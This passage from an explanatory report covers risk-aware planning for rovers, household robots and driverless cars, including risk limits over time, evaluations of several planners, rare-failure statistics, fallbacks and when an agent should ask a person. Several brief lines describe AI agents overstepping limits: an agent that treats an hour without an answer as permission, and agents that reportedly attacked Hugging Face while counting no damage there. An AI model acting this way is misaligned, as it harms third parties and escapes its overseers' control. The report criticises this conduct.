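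### When the agent measures its risk again

A plan can meet its risk bound at the start and still lead to a state where the remaining risk exceeds that bound. Suppose the operators of the rover at the junction allow a risk of 0.6% instead of 0.5%. The rover can now plan to take the short way in all weather, because the total risk is 0.56%. But one time in five it will arrive in dust, when the short way has a risk of 2%. If it applies the 0.6% bound again then, it will reject the plan and take the long way.

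Lamarre and colleagues cite Huang, Jasour and colleagues' *Hybrid Risk-Aware Conditional Planning with Applications in Autonomous Vehicles* for this problem. Lamarre's group avoids it by applying the bound at every point along the planned route. At the junction, the agent would then take the long way in dust from the outset, which would raise the average journey from 10 minutes to 14.

The stricter rule isn't obviously better. An operator who cares only about how many rovers are lost over many trips has no reason to object to the original plan, since the 0.56% already includes its 2% risk in dust. Someone whose safety depends on the rover on a dusty day could object, because the lower risk on clear days doesn't protect them. A bound on risk at the start may be enough for a machine alone on the Moon, but the case for a bound in every situation is much stronger for a car among pedestrians.

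A rover that limits its probability of failure can't contradict itself in the opposite way, by rejecting a plan in the morning that it is certain to approve at noon. The risk at the start is the average of the risks that the rover may face later, so if each of those is within the limit, the risk at the start is too. CVaR lacks this property, so a robot that limits CVaR could reject such a plan.

A rover can also avoid contradicting itself by keeping its risk penalty λ instead of its bound. With a λ of 500 minutes, the short way is the better choice both at the start and when the rover finds dust at the junction. The backward calculation guarantees this consistency as long as the model and λ stay the same. After a fault or a discovery that the model did not include, the planner should calculate a new λ, and it then has to decide how much of the original bound is left.

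### Limits per day, per mission and per remaining lifetime

If the failure rate is constant, the total risk eventually exceeds any fixed bound. With a 0.01% chance of loss each day, the total passes 1% after 101 days, 10% after just under three years, and 50% after 19 years. A smaller daily risk only delays this. Learning can limit the total if it lowers the daily risk quickly enough, but wear raises the daily risk, and even a parked rover can fail. Eventually the risk of even the safest available plan exceeds what is left of the bound.

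A limit on risk therefore has to specify a period, and the choice of period changes how the agent behaves. The figures below are for an agent on a 1,000-day mission that uses all the risk it is allowed and spreads it evenly over the time ahead.

| Limit | Chance of loss in 1,000 days | What happens after that |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% per day | 9.5% | The same limit continues, and the total reaches 31% after ten years |
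| 10% for the whole mission | 10% | The agent has no risk left to take |
| 10% for the remaining lifetime, renewed every day | 55% | The agent had a 10% risk on its last day alone |

A daily limit is simple and needs no end date, but it works like an even split of the risk over time. Suppose a rover could cross a ridge, at a risk of 0.5%, to reach a place where it could work safely for a year. A limit of 0.01% per day rules out the crossing, no matter how little risk the rover has taken over the past hundred days.

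A limit for the whole mission allows the agent to save up risk for such a crossing, but it has to keep track of the risk it has already taken. Halfway through the 1,000 days, an agent that has spread its risk evenly has 5.1% left to take. If it instead allows itself a fresh 10% for the remaining 500 days, it doubles its daily risk. An agent that resets its allowance to 10% every morning is more likely than not to be lost before the end, even though each of its plans met a 10% limit.

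For work with no end date, a limit on the rate of failure makes more sense than a limit on the total risk. At a 0.01% chance of failure per day, an agent lasts 10,000 days on average, or about 27 years, and its operators can judge whether that is long enough. A fixed penalty for failure also works without an end date, so the critic who prefers penalties has a stronger case here than for a single landing. If people can inspect the agent, they can instead limit the total risk for each period between inspections. The agent can then take more risk on the days when it is worth most, and whoever renews the limit does so knowing that this adds to the risk already taken.

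## How well does risk-aware planning work, and what if its estimates are wrong?

A rover can keep its calculated risk below 1% on every drive while its true risk is several times higher, because the limit applies only to the probabilities in its model. A convincing test therefore has to count the robot's actual failures, but many published tests compare only the risks the planners calculate.

### Calculated risks and counted collisions

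*Risk-Aware Kinodynamic Motion Planning Under Uncertainty For Safe Navigation on Planetary Environments* (Kelkar, Dokania and Nakka, 2026) tests a rover planner that tries random movements until it finds a good path to the goal, then adjusts that path to make it smoother and safer. When the search ignored risk, the path ran between two high-risk areas and had a calculated collision risk of 0.94. The adjustment lowered this to 0.29, a reduction of about 69%. When the search included a cost for risk, the planner chose a different route, and the final risk was 0.006 with almost the same control effort. The paper also claims a reduction of about 97% but doesn't specify which two figures it compares. Going from 0.29 to 0.006 would be a reduction of 98%.

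These figures are not collision rates. The planner gives each point on the path a score for each obstacle,

exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the distance from the obstacle's edge and σ is the uncertainty about that edge, which the user sets. It then combines the points as if each were a separate, independent chance of a crash. A point at a distance of 2σ from a single obstacle scores 0.135. Five such points in a row give a total of 0.52, and 20 give 0.95, so dividing the same stretch of path more finely makes it look more dangerous. The scores can still show which of two paths keeps farther from uncertain obstacles, but a score of 0.94 doesn't mean that the rover would crash 94 times in 100.

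The researchers also tested a small rover on loose ground. It followed its planned path with a typical error of 6 centimetres, even though its wheels slipped. However, it got its position from an external camera system, which rovers on Mars don't have. The researchers don't report how often the rover hit anything with either version of the planner.

In *STEP*, Fan, Otsu and colleagues (2021) describe a planner for rough ground that uses CVaR, the average loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes. They ran 50 simulations on random maps, with a goal 8 metres away and several levels of caution. The robot made long detours over safer ground at the most cautious setting and took shorter paths at the least cautious. Operators could use such results to choose a setting, but the simulations left out errors in locating the robot and following its path.

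Simulations are more informative when they count collisions. Schmittle (2025), in *Off-Road Navigation Under Sensing Uncertainty*, simulated robots whose sensors gave the right reading for 96%, 72% or 61% of the points on a map. Schmittle's planner generates many maps that fit what the robot has seen, finds a path on some of them, and tests each path on all of them. In examples with the noisiest sensors, a planner that didn't account for how bad a collision would be hit many obstacles, and another that relied on a single generated map kept turning back. In these examples, Schmittle's planner took a more direct path than either and hit nothing.

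### Robots in the laboratory, underground and on Mars

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory built a snake-like robot called EELS to explore icy vents on Saturn's moon Enceladus. The robot's estimate of its position becomes less certain as it moves. It can stop and raise its head to look around, but this takes time. *Toward system level autonomy for planetary subglacial access missions* (Daddi, 2024) describes a planner that decides when the robot should stop and look. The planner calculates the probability of hitting an obstacle and keeps it below a set limit. With a tighter limit, the robot stays farther from obstacles and looks around more often.

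In laboratory runs with this planner, EELS reached its goal all three times. When it followed a fixed list of commands instead, it succeeded twice and hit an obstacle three times. Eight runs are too few to rule out chance. Given five successes in eight runs, all three planned runs would still have avoided a collision about 18% of the time if the planner made no difference. The comparison also doesn't show whether limiting risk helped or just sensing the surroundings, because the robot did neither when it followed fixed commands.

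STEP has had harder tests. It builds a map from laser scans, estimates the danger of each patch of ground from slope, steps and gaps in the data, and treats a patch as an obstacle if its CVaR is too high. Fan and colleagues report that a four-legged robot using STEP explored an entire lava tube in California, covering 420 metres in 24 minutes, and that a wheeled robot explored two levels of an abandoned subway. The team's previous planner, which didn't use probabilities, had kept changing its route as sensor noise made obstacles appear and disappear. This is the closest the field tests come to a comparison, but Fan and colleagues don't count how often either planner got into trouble.

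The same team, CoSTAR, then used STEP in the 2021 final of the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Robots searched tunnels, rooms and caves in a prize run that lasted an hour. A later paper, also titled *STEP* (Dixit, Fan and colleagues, 2023), describes six difficult areas, including a cluttered warehouse, a staircase and a cave opening so low that a person would have to crawl. It reports that the robots planned safe paths in all six, but gives no failure rate and does not compare STEP with another planner on the same course. Another team won (*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*, 2022), but scores depended on finding objects as well as on moving safely, so the ranking is not a test of risk-aware planning either.

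The Perseverance rover has a much longer record. Its navigation software applies fixed limits on tilt and clearance instead of calculating the probability of losing the rover, and it rejects a path if the rover could break those limits in the worst position the ground allows. The rover has driven itself for more than 40 kilometres under these rules, which is strong evidence that cautious fixed limits can keep a rover working for years. No rover using a risk limit has driven over the same ground, so we can't say how much more science it would have done or whether it would have survived.

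### Household robots that check their own plans

Household robots face dangers that a map of slopes doesn't cover. Suppose someone asks a robot to water a plant next to a power strip. The robot sees the strip, fetches the water, and returns to a spot where it can't see the strip. If its planner considers only the current image, the robot will pour the water without taking the power strip into account.

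*Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeMem, a system that records the objects a robot has seen and how they relate to one another. A language model proposes each action and a separate one checks it against this record, all without calculating a probability. If the action looks dangerous, the second model sends it back with a reason, so the robot might move the plant away from the strip first.

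In simulations where the robot had a single camera, SafeMem completed 59% of tasks safely. The same planner without the checker or the record also completed 59% of tasks, but none safely. Adding only the checker raised safe completion to 21%. Giving the checker every past picture instead of the record lowered this to 13%, so the extra data helped only when it was organised.

On a real robot arm, SafeMem succeeded safely in all 40 runs, while the planner alone did so in two of 40. This is a much better test than the field runs, because both systems did the same tasks and the researchers counted the results. But the 40 runs covered only four tasks, which the researchers designed to match the kinds of hazard SafeMem checks for, so the results can't show how often SafeMem would miss a danger in an ordinary home.

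Another system, described in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak, 2026), checks whether a request makes sense before the robot plans anything. A language model scores each instruction from 0 to 1 for ambiguity, for mentioning things that don't exist, and for contradicting the map. Fixed thresholds then determine whether the robot acts, asks or refuses. The test used 206 written instructions for a simulated flat and no physical robot.

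| Type of instruction | Right decision with risk scores | Right decision without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 87.8% | 58.5% |
| Contradicts the map | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Mentions a missing object | 82.5% | 92.5% |
| All 206, including ordinary requests | 84.0% | 82.0% |

Both systems used the same language model and map-search tools. The risk scores helped a lot with ambiguity, but the overall gain was only four instructions. A simpler planner without risk scores or distance information did slightly better than both, at 85.0%.

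The largest of these comparisons, Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues' *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (2026), covers three planners on seven simulated household tasks. In these tasks, objects may be missing, hidden or away from the location stored in the robot's memory. Each planner attempted 450 episodes. ReAct, in which a language model chooses one action at a time and observes the result, succeeded in 45.3% of episodes. Tru-POMDP, which keeps a weighted list of hypotheses about where objects are and plans over all of them, succeeded in 33%.

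This is evidence against assuming that explicit probabilities make a robot more capable. Tru-POMDP failed in 17.8% of its episodes because it had no hypotheses to plan with, a problem that ReAct can't have. But the episodes measured whether the robots finished their tasks, not whether they caused harm. ReAct also sometimes kept searching the same places for an object that wasn't there, which an estimate of probability might have prevented.

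None of these tests compared a risk-aware agent with a risk-neutral one over months. The longest timed run with explicit risk estimates was the hour-long prize run, and the household tests ended after a single task. A longer comparison wouldn't need many robots if the difference in risk were large. With the invented figures for the inspection robot, about two of ten robots on the fast route would survive 500 hours, compared with about nine of ten on the slow route. The experiment would take three weeks and destroy about nine robots.

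### Why rare failures are hard to measure

An agent that works for years needs a very low failure rate, and a short test can't establish one. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of n trials without a failure, equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. To show that a failure rate is below 0.01%, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. The inspection robot's slow route takes half an hour, so that many trips would take 15,000 hours, or about 21 months of continuous running. One loss during testing would raise the requirement to about 47,000 trips.

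EELS succeeded in all three of its trials, but by the exact formula its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 63%. SafeMem was safe in all 40 of its runs, so its failure rate could plausibly be as high as 7%, and that limit applies only to the four tasks tested.

Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation for driverless cars in the RAND Corporation's 2016 report *Driving to Safety*. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles if the true rate were the same as that of human drivers.

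At their mid-2025 pace of two million miles a week, Waymo's cars would have driven a total of about 240 million miles by late November 2026. The fleet has grown, so the total may already be past 275 million. But 275 million miles is enough only if nobody has died in a crash involving the cars. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. At two million miles a week, reaching 8.8 billion miles would still take about 80 years.

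Injuries are far more common than deaths, so Waymo can already make a good case about injury rates. But Waymo keeps changing its software, and miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

Simulation can supply billions of miles of driving, but it includes only the kinds of accidents that the engineers thought of, at the rates they chose. It is useful for finding mistakes in a planner, but it can't show that the probabilities are right.

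### How wrong estimates affect a plan

Suppose a rover plans to pass a cliff edge. Its planner assumes that its position error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre, but the true figure is 1.5 metres.

| Intended risk of going over | Distance the rover keeps | True risk | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 m | 6.0% | 6 times |
| 0.1% | 3.09 m | 2.0% | 20 times |
| 0.01% | 3.72 m | 0.66% | 66 times |

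A stricter risk limit still makes the rover safer. But the same model error matters more as the limit gets tighter, because the planner then relies on the tail of the probability distribution, where the rover has the fewest measurements. A 0.01% limit is therefore not a guarantee, and the actual risk can be much higher.

Wrong estimates can also change which plan looks best. Suppose the inspection robot has a 100-hour job and both of its routes are five times as dangerous as the operators think. The operators expect to average 259 trips on the fast route and 198 on the slow one, so they choose the fast route. The true averages are 155 and 190, so the slow route is better. On a 500-hour job, the same mistake would not change their choice, because the slow route is better under both the estimated and the true risks, but they would lose the robot more often than they expected.

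If the model leaves out a hazard, the planner in effect gives it a probability of zero. STEP does not predict how obstacles will move, so Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that a robot using it can't plan to avoid falling debris or rubble that shifts under its feet. SafeMem can't warn about an object it has never seen, such as a cable hidden under a rug.

Conditions can also change after the agent has learned about them. In the household comparison, Muriki and colleagues scored each planner on how much of the task it completed and how few actions it wasted. ReAct's score fell from 0.71 with accurate memories to 0.52 with outdated ones. Oddly, Tru-POMDP's score rose from 0.39 to 0.47. The researchers suggest that finding something out of place may have prompted Tru-POMDP to explore more, but their results don't establish this.

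Planners are often wrong about how failures relate to one another. Suppose a robot's two sensors each miss one hazard in a thousand. If they fail independently, both miss the same hazard once in a million. But if one miss in 20 comes from something that blinds both sensors, such as dust or a low sun, both miss about one hazard in 20,000, which is 50 times as many. Kelkar and colleagues' planner treats every obstacle as an independent source of failure, but a badly aligned camera can shift the whole map to one side and put every obstacle in the wrong place at once.

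### Planning against a set of probabilities

An agent whose probability estimates may be wrong can judge each action by its worst average outcome across a set of possible probability distributions. Engineers call this distributionally robust planning. Akella and colleagues point out that CVaR already works this way, as does every other risk measure that meets the first four of the certification agency's axioms.

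For the 5% CVaR, the set includes all probabilities that make no outcome more than 20 times as likely as originally estimated. Action A, from the earlier example, usually costs 10 but has a 1% chance of an accident that costs 1,000. If the chance of an accident rises from 1% to 20%, the average cost is 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 10, or 208, which equals the CVaR calculated for A earlier. A robot that minimises the 5% CVaR therefore allows for an accident being 20 times as likely as it estimated.

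Dixit (2023), in *Risk-Aware Planning and Control in Extreme Environments*, uses a different set, based on the total variation distance. This is the largest amount by which two sets of probabilities, p and q, can disagree about the chance of any event:

distance = ½ × Σ |p − q|

If the agent trusts its probability estimates to within a distance r, the worst-case average cost comes from moving a probability of r from the lowest-cost outcomes to the highest-cost one. With r at one percentage point, A's chance of an accident rises from 1% to 2% and its average cost rises from 19.9 to 29.8. Action B always costs 22, so B is now the better choice. A has the lower worst-case average cost only if the agent knows its probabilities to within about 0.2 percentage points.

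The same method works with a limit on the probability of failure. The agent adds r to a plan's calculated risk and accepts the plan only if the total is within the bound Δ. With a bound of 1% and an r of 0.4 percentage points, it accepts only plans with a calculated risk of 0.6% or less. If r is larger than the bound, it can't accept any plan. An agent with a bound of 0.01% would have to know its probabilities to within 0.01 percentage points, and would again need tens of thousands of trials to learn them that well. Dixit's illustrated simulation had a much looser bound of 50%, with an r of 40 percentage points.

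A bigger set gives more protection but leaves fewer plans to choose from, so someone still has to judge how wrong the estimates might be. Neither set helps with a hazard missing from the model. Multiplying a probability of zero by 20 still gives zero, and Dixit's method can only move probability between outcomes the designers have listed.

### Updating the estimates and watching for trouble

An agent can also correct its estimates as it works. Dixit's method does this for moving obstacles, such as a flying frisbee that a drone has to dodge. The drone predicts where the frisbee will go and draws a margin around the prediction that should contain the frisbee, say, 95% of the time. If the frisbee goes outside the margin, the software makes the next one wider, and if it stays inside, slightly narrower. Each miss moves the setting that controls the margin's width 19 times as far as a success moves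 it back, so over a long run the frisbee goes outside the margin about one time in 20, even if it starts to behave differently.

This method, called adaptive conformal prediction, widens its margin after a miss, so it needs misses to be frequent and harmless. A drone can make many predictions during one throw, and most misses don't cause a collision, but a rover that has driven off a cliff can't benefit from a wider margin. The 95% is also an average over time, so the misses may cluster just when the obstacle changes direction.

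A rover could check its risk estimates over many drives. Suppose its model predicts heavy wheel slip on one drive in 20, but the wheels slip heavily on five of the next 20 drives. If the model were right and the drives were independent, at least five heavy slips would occur in only about one of every 400 sets of 20 drives. The rover could then keep farther from slopes until it had better estimates.

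A simpler approach is a runtime monitor, a separate program that overrides the planner if one of a few measurements goes out of range. If a wheeled robot using STEP tilts too far, it backs out along the path it came by. When the team forced a robot into a dangerous tilt on a pile of rubble, it recovered. *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025) describes similar rules for Proxima, one of the team's drones. The drone flies home when its battery falls to 40% or when a waypoint takes too long to reach, and lands if it can no longer work out its position.

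Monitors can catch some dangers that the planner underestimated, because they don't depend on accurate probabilities. But they only help if the agent can measure a warning sign and has a response that still works when the warning comes. Ingenuity had no such response, because its emergency landing needed the navigation that had just gone wrong.

### When caution stops the robot

An agent that allows for every possible error may reject every action. Trautman and Krause named one form of this the "freezing robot problem" in their 2010 paper *Unfreezing the Robot*. A robot in a crowd predicts where each person might walk, and the range of possibilities widens the further ahead it looks. Suppose it calculates a 0.1% chance of bumping into each person as it crosses a hall, and its limit for the whole crossing is 1%. It can pass five people, because the total risk is 0.5%, but with 20 people the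 total is 2%, so it stands still.

Better predictions of each person alone don't keep a robot from getting stuck in a crowd, because they leave out how people make room for one another. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2015) therefore tested a planner that expects people to cooperate. In a study of 488 runs, a planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best version that expected it, so expecting cooperation improved safety as well as helping the robot move. The danger is that a small child, or someone looking at a phone, may not step aside.

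STEP takes a blunter approach, gradually accepting more risk if it can't find a path at its usual level of caution, until it finds one. This makes sense for a robot already stuck on dangerous ground, where staying put may end the mission. But a risk limit that rises whenever no path meets it doesn't guarantee anything, so an operator who wants a firm limit would have to switch this feature off.

SafeMem has a similar problem when its checker keeps rejecting the planner's proposals. To avoid an endless loop, the planner ignores each warning with a probability of 20%. When the researchers made the planner follow every warning, unsafe results fell from six tasks in 17 to three, and the share of tasks completed safely rose from 59% to 67%, although the robot could take longer to decide. They recommend that a robot doing more dangerous work stop instead of ignoring warnings at random.

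More information can reduce both danger and delay. Raising its head lets EELS take a shorter path past an obstacle, because it has less uncertainty about its position to allow for. Schmittle's planner was also both safer and more direct, because it checked each path against many possible maps. An agent can't get that information if looking takes too long or its sensors can't detect the hazard.

Researchers can also mistake poor planning for caution. Sobczak and colleagues' system produced the right plan for only 26 of 61 valid multi-step requests when it used risk scores, compared with 40 when it had the same tools without the scores. The researchers attribute the drop to a more conservative strategy. But the system declined or queried 17 of these requests with risk scores and 13 without them, so extra caution accounts for only four of the 14 lost plans. The other ten were lost because the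 robot went ahead with a wrong plan.

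## When should an agent stop or ask for help, and who sets the acceptable risk?

A robot that stops because every route looks too dangerous may still come to harm where it stands. Stopping, retreating and calling a person are *fallbacks*, actions an agent takes when it can't continue safely. Each has risks, which the agent or its designers have to compare with the risk of carrying on.

### Fallbacks that work in one place and fail in another

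A spacecraft's usual fallback is safe mode, in which it switches off equipment it doesn't need, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and waits for instructions. Between planets, it loses little except time by doing this, because it keeps coasting and has almost nothing to hit. If it did the same during a landing, it would keep falling and crash, so it has to finish landing with whatever equipment still works.

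A driverless car's fallback is the "minimal risk condition", the kind of stop Cruise's software was attempting when its car dragged a woman along the road. In January 2020, *Minimal risk condition*, from the British standards body BSI, defined it as a state in which the likelihood of a collision is minimised. By June, BSI had changed this to a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The newer wording no longer implies that the car has found the safest place to stop.

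Suppose a self-driving car's camera fails on a fast road. If the car stops in its lane, there is a 0.2% chance that another vehicle will hit it before help arrives. On the shoulder that chance is 0.02%, but getting there without the camera adds a 0.1% risk. The total risk is then 0.12%, so the car should drive to the shoulder. If a second camera has also failed and getting to the shoulder carries a 0.3% risk, the car should stop in its lane.

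New UN rules on automated driving let the manufacturer choose where a car ends up and how it gets there. The *ADS guidance and interpretation document* from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that publishes regulators' working papers, summarises proposed guidance under which the car could stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder, leave the highway or go to the nearest parking spot. A standard from ISO (2024), the international standards organisation, covers how a car should choose between such manoeuvres, but it has test procedures only for the two simplest, a straight stop and a stop within the lane.

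Regulators may also not hear about bad fallbacks. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from an association of vehicle engineers, notes a gap in the UN rules on reporting failed fallbacks. Manufacturers need not report a fallback in which the car stops in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other traffic on the way there. Other rules may still require them to report any injury, but the count of failed fallbacks would leave out some of the cases that engineers most need to study.

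An underwater vehicle can't surface under an ice shelf, so its best fallback may be to turn round. Suppose it is 14 kilometres in and a fault gives it a 5% chance of breaking down on each kilometre of the way back. It would have a 49% chance of reaching open water, whereas floating up against the ice would almost certainly mean losing it. The vehicle also needs a higher threshold for giving up than it does in open water, where it can surface for any minor fault because a false alarm wastes only a few hours. Under ice it should ignore faults less dangerous than the fallback.

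A software agent can usually pause safely before an action it cannot undo, but pausing partway through is much less safe. If an agent has moved half of a shop's orders to a new database, the shop may not work until someone replies, so the agent should ask before it starts. It also needs a rule for what to do if no one replies. An agent that treats an hour without an answer as permission will go ahead whenever its supervisor is away for an hour.

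### Finding a way out of lunar shadow

Some ground near the Moon's south pole never gets sunlight, and scientists want to explore it because it contains water ice. A solar-powered rover can enter it on battery power but has to reach sunlight again before the battery runs out. Long shadows also move across the surrounding ground, so a place that is sunny when the rover sets out may be dark when it arrives.

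Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly (2023) explain in *Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar Permanently Shadowed Regions* how to calculate the kind of recovery policy that the rover in their later mission planner follows after a fault. At each step the rover can wait or drive to one of the eight neighbouring squares on the map. As in the later planner, faults occur at random and each stops the rover for a fixed time. The model adds this delay at the square the rover is leaving if the fault occurs in the first half of a drive, and at the next square if it occurs in the second half.

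Some states count as safe because the rover is in a suitable place with enough charge. For every other state, the method uses dynamic programming to find the action that gives the best chance of reaching a safe one.

In this example with invented numbers, the rover is 4 kilometres from sunlit ground, a drive of six hours. Faults occur every 5 kilometres on average and each takes ten hours to clear. The rover has to arrive within 20 hours, before the ground goes dark, so it can afford one fault but not two. It can expect 4/5, or 0.8, faults on the way, and the chance of having at most one is

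e^(−0.8) × (1 + 0.8) = 81%

If scientists want another four hours of measurements first, the chance is still 81%, because the remaining 16 hours are exactly enough for the drive and one fault. If they want five hours, the chance drops to 45%, because that leaves no time for a fault. A rule such as "leave when the battery falls to 40%" would not account for this drop, since the battery is hardly any lower after five hours than after four.

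Sudden drops like this also make rounding dangerous. A computer can store results only for certain times and battery levels. Suppose its table shows a 45% chance of survival with 14 hours left and 81% with 16 hours left, and the rover has 15.5. Using the nearest entry gives 81%, and interpolating between the two gives 72%. The correct figure is 45%, because 15.5 hours isn't enough time for both the drive and a fault. Lamarre and colleagues show that both shortcuts can be too optimistic for a rover with random delays, and use a more cautious calculation.

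Their model optimistically assumes that the rover always knows its state and never develops a fault while waiting. A faulty battery gauge could make the true chance of survival lower than the calculated one. Calling Earth still leaves the rover in danger, because the delay includes the time controllers take to solve the problem, and the rover has to survive in the dark while they work.

### Learning when to act alone

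A delivery robot on a university campus can usually wait in safety, but every request for help takes up someone's time. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, describe a robot that learns from people's responses how much help it needs. For each action it chooses one of four levels of autonomy:

1. *No autonomy.* A person does the action or controls the robot.
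2. *Verified autonomy.* The robot asks for approval before it acts.
3. *Supervised autonomy.* The robot acts while a person watches, ready to take over.
4. *Unsupervised autonomy.* The robot acts alone.

The robot plans its actions to keep down a total penalty that covers the task itself, the level it works at and the burden on the person. To do this, it has to predict whether the person will approve, refuse, take over or do nothing, and it learns these probabilities from experience. Designers can also forbid certain levels for certain actions, such as crossing a road unsupervised, and the robot can't override that however much approval it gets.

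Basich and colleagues define the robot's competence at an action as the most efficient level of autonomy it could use if it knew exactly how likely each human response was. Competence therefore depends on the supervisor as well as the robot. A nervous supervisor who refuses everything lowers it, even if the robot drives very well, while a careless one who approves everything raises it. The robot learns what people will allow, which is a good guide to safety only if they judge well.

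A supervisor may also use information that the robot ignores. At a crosswalk, the robot might consider only the number of cars nearby, while its supervisor also looks at the weather and how far the robot can see, so the supervisor's answers seem random to the robot. In Basich and colleagues' approach, when the robot can't confidently predict any response to an action, it searches its sensor data for something that would explain the answers. Suppose people approve half of its requests to open doors. Once it takes the size of the door into account, it may find that they always approve light doors and always refuse heavy ones.

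Telling light doors from heavy ones could save time. Suppose half the doors are heavy, approval takes a person one minute, and opening a door for the robot takes five. Asking at every door then takes 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 minutes of the person's time on average. A robot that opens the light doors alone and hands over the heavy ones reduces the average to 2.5 minutes. In Basich and colleagues' simulated deliveries, a robot that could add features to distinguish such cases incurred lower penalties than one that couldn't.

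The method doesn't help if the sensors can't detect what the supervisor sees. It also assumes that people answer consistently, though a tired supervisor may not. At the unsupervised level, the robot gets no feedback. If the university fits stiffer hinges to its light doors, nobody will be there to refuse the robot permission to open them, so an operator would need to spot-check unsupervised actions.

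In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose five levels of autonomy for software agents, based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They argue that developers should choose the level deliberately instead of raising it whenever an agent becomes more capable. A very capable agent can be required to consult its user before each action, while a simple program that only does calculations can safely run all day by itself. They also suggest that an outside body could certify how autonomously an agent behaves. The certificate would cover the agent as a whole, whereas Basich and colleagues' robot can use a different level of autonomy at each door.

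### When is a question worth asking?

An agent should ask when the expected harm avoided is greater than the cost of the delay and of the person's time. Let p be the chance that the action is harmful, L the loss if it is, and q the chance that the person notices the problem. If D is the cost of the delay and T the cost of the person's time, the agent should ask when

p × q × L > D + T

Suppose a software agent is about to change the settings of a live online shop and could ask a person to check the change first. The change has a 0.5% chance of causing a failure equivalent to losing 100 hours, or 6,000 minutes, of work. The person would notice the problem 90% of the time, so asking avoids an average loss of 0.005 × 0.9 × 6,000, or 27 minutes. If asking delays the work by ten minutes and the person spends two minutes reading the request, it takes 12 minutes in total, and the agent should ask.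 If the chance of failure is only 0.1%, asking avoids a loss of just 5.4 minutes and isn't worth it. The break-even chance is about 0.22%.

At night, waiting for an answer might take eight hours, and the formula would then favour going ahead without asking. But the agent could leave the question for the morning and do other work in the meantime, so it would lose much less time. It could also save the old settings before acting. If that takes five minutes and cuts the loss from 6,000 minutes to 60, the average loss falls from 30 minutes to 0.3, and the agent no longer needs to ask anyone. The formula gives sensible results only if the agent compares all its options, not just asking and acting.

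The rule also relies on the agent's own estimate of p. An agent that is sure a live database is a test one won't ask before deleting it. L includes only the harm the agent counts, so the rule would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face if they gave no weight to damage there. For a few actions, such as deleting live data, designers should require approval regardless of the calculation. The formula is also risk-neutral, so designers should give a loss that would bankrupt the owner more weight than its expected value.

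### When there are too many questions

The chance that the person notices a problem, q, depends on how many other requests they have to read. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day. Ten are risky, each with a 1% chance of being harmful, and 190 are routine, each with a 0.01% chance. Suppose also that the person notices 90% of the harmful requests when reviewing ten a day, but only 20% when reviewing 200.

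| Agent asks about | Harmful actions stopped per day | Harmful actions missed per day | Average time between misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten risky actions | 0.090 | 0.029 | 34 days |
| All 200 actions | 0.024 | 0.095 | 11 days |

Asking about every action lets through more than three times as much harm as asking about only some, and requires 20 times as many reviews. It would be safer only if the reviewer still noticed at least 76% of harmful actions while reading 200 requests a day.

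Each question therefore does some harm that the formula leaves out, because it makes the person less attentive to the others. A question about a routine action stops 0.00009 harmful actions on average. If it also lowers the person's chance of noticing harm in the ten risky requests by a tenth of a percentage point, it lets through 0.0001 harmful actions on average, which is more than it stops. The agent should add this harm to T. These percentages are invented, but an operator could measure the real ones by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that the person ought to refuse.

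### Landing on Mars at 91% and 96%

Someone has to decide how bad a loss would be (L) or how often it may happen (Δ), because data alone can't settle either. For example, Ono and colleagues report that the minimum chance of a safe landing was set at 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity.

The operators were therefore willing to accept a 9% chance of losing Spirit. Such a high risk to an expensive machine was more reasonable because NASA had sent two. If both landings had been exactly at their thresholds and independent of each other, there would have been an 87% chance that both rovers survived and a 99.6% chance that at least one did. The 99.6% figure would have been too optimistic if the rovers shared a design flaw.

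The choice was also fairly easy to justify because the people who would lose the rovers were mostly the people who would benefit from them, and there was nobody at the landing site to be hurt. Similarly, the director who capped the risk of losing Autosub3 was risking his own centre's vehicle. A company that runs cars on public roads, however, is also risking other people's lives.

### What regulators require of driverless cars

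In June 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle regulation approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a car must drive at least as well as a competent human and pose no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must also have audited systems for managing safety and must keep monitoring their cars on the road.

UN Regulation No. 185, the version of the rules for countries that approve vehicles before sale, can't enter into force before the end of January 2027, which is later than the article's estimate of about a month. Under the official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, countries have six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted and enters into force unless more than a fifth of them do.

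Under the rules, each manufacturer writes a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that its system is safe enough, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The rules set no maximum crash rate. The national approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation No. 185. A designated assessor reviews it under a parallel global rule, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In March, Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests (minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*).

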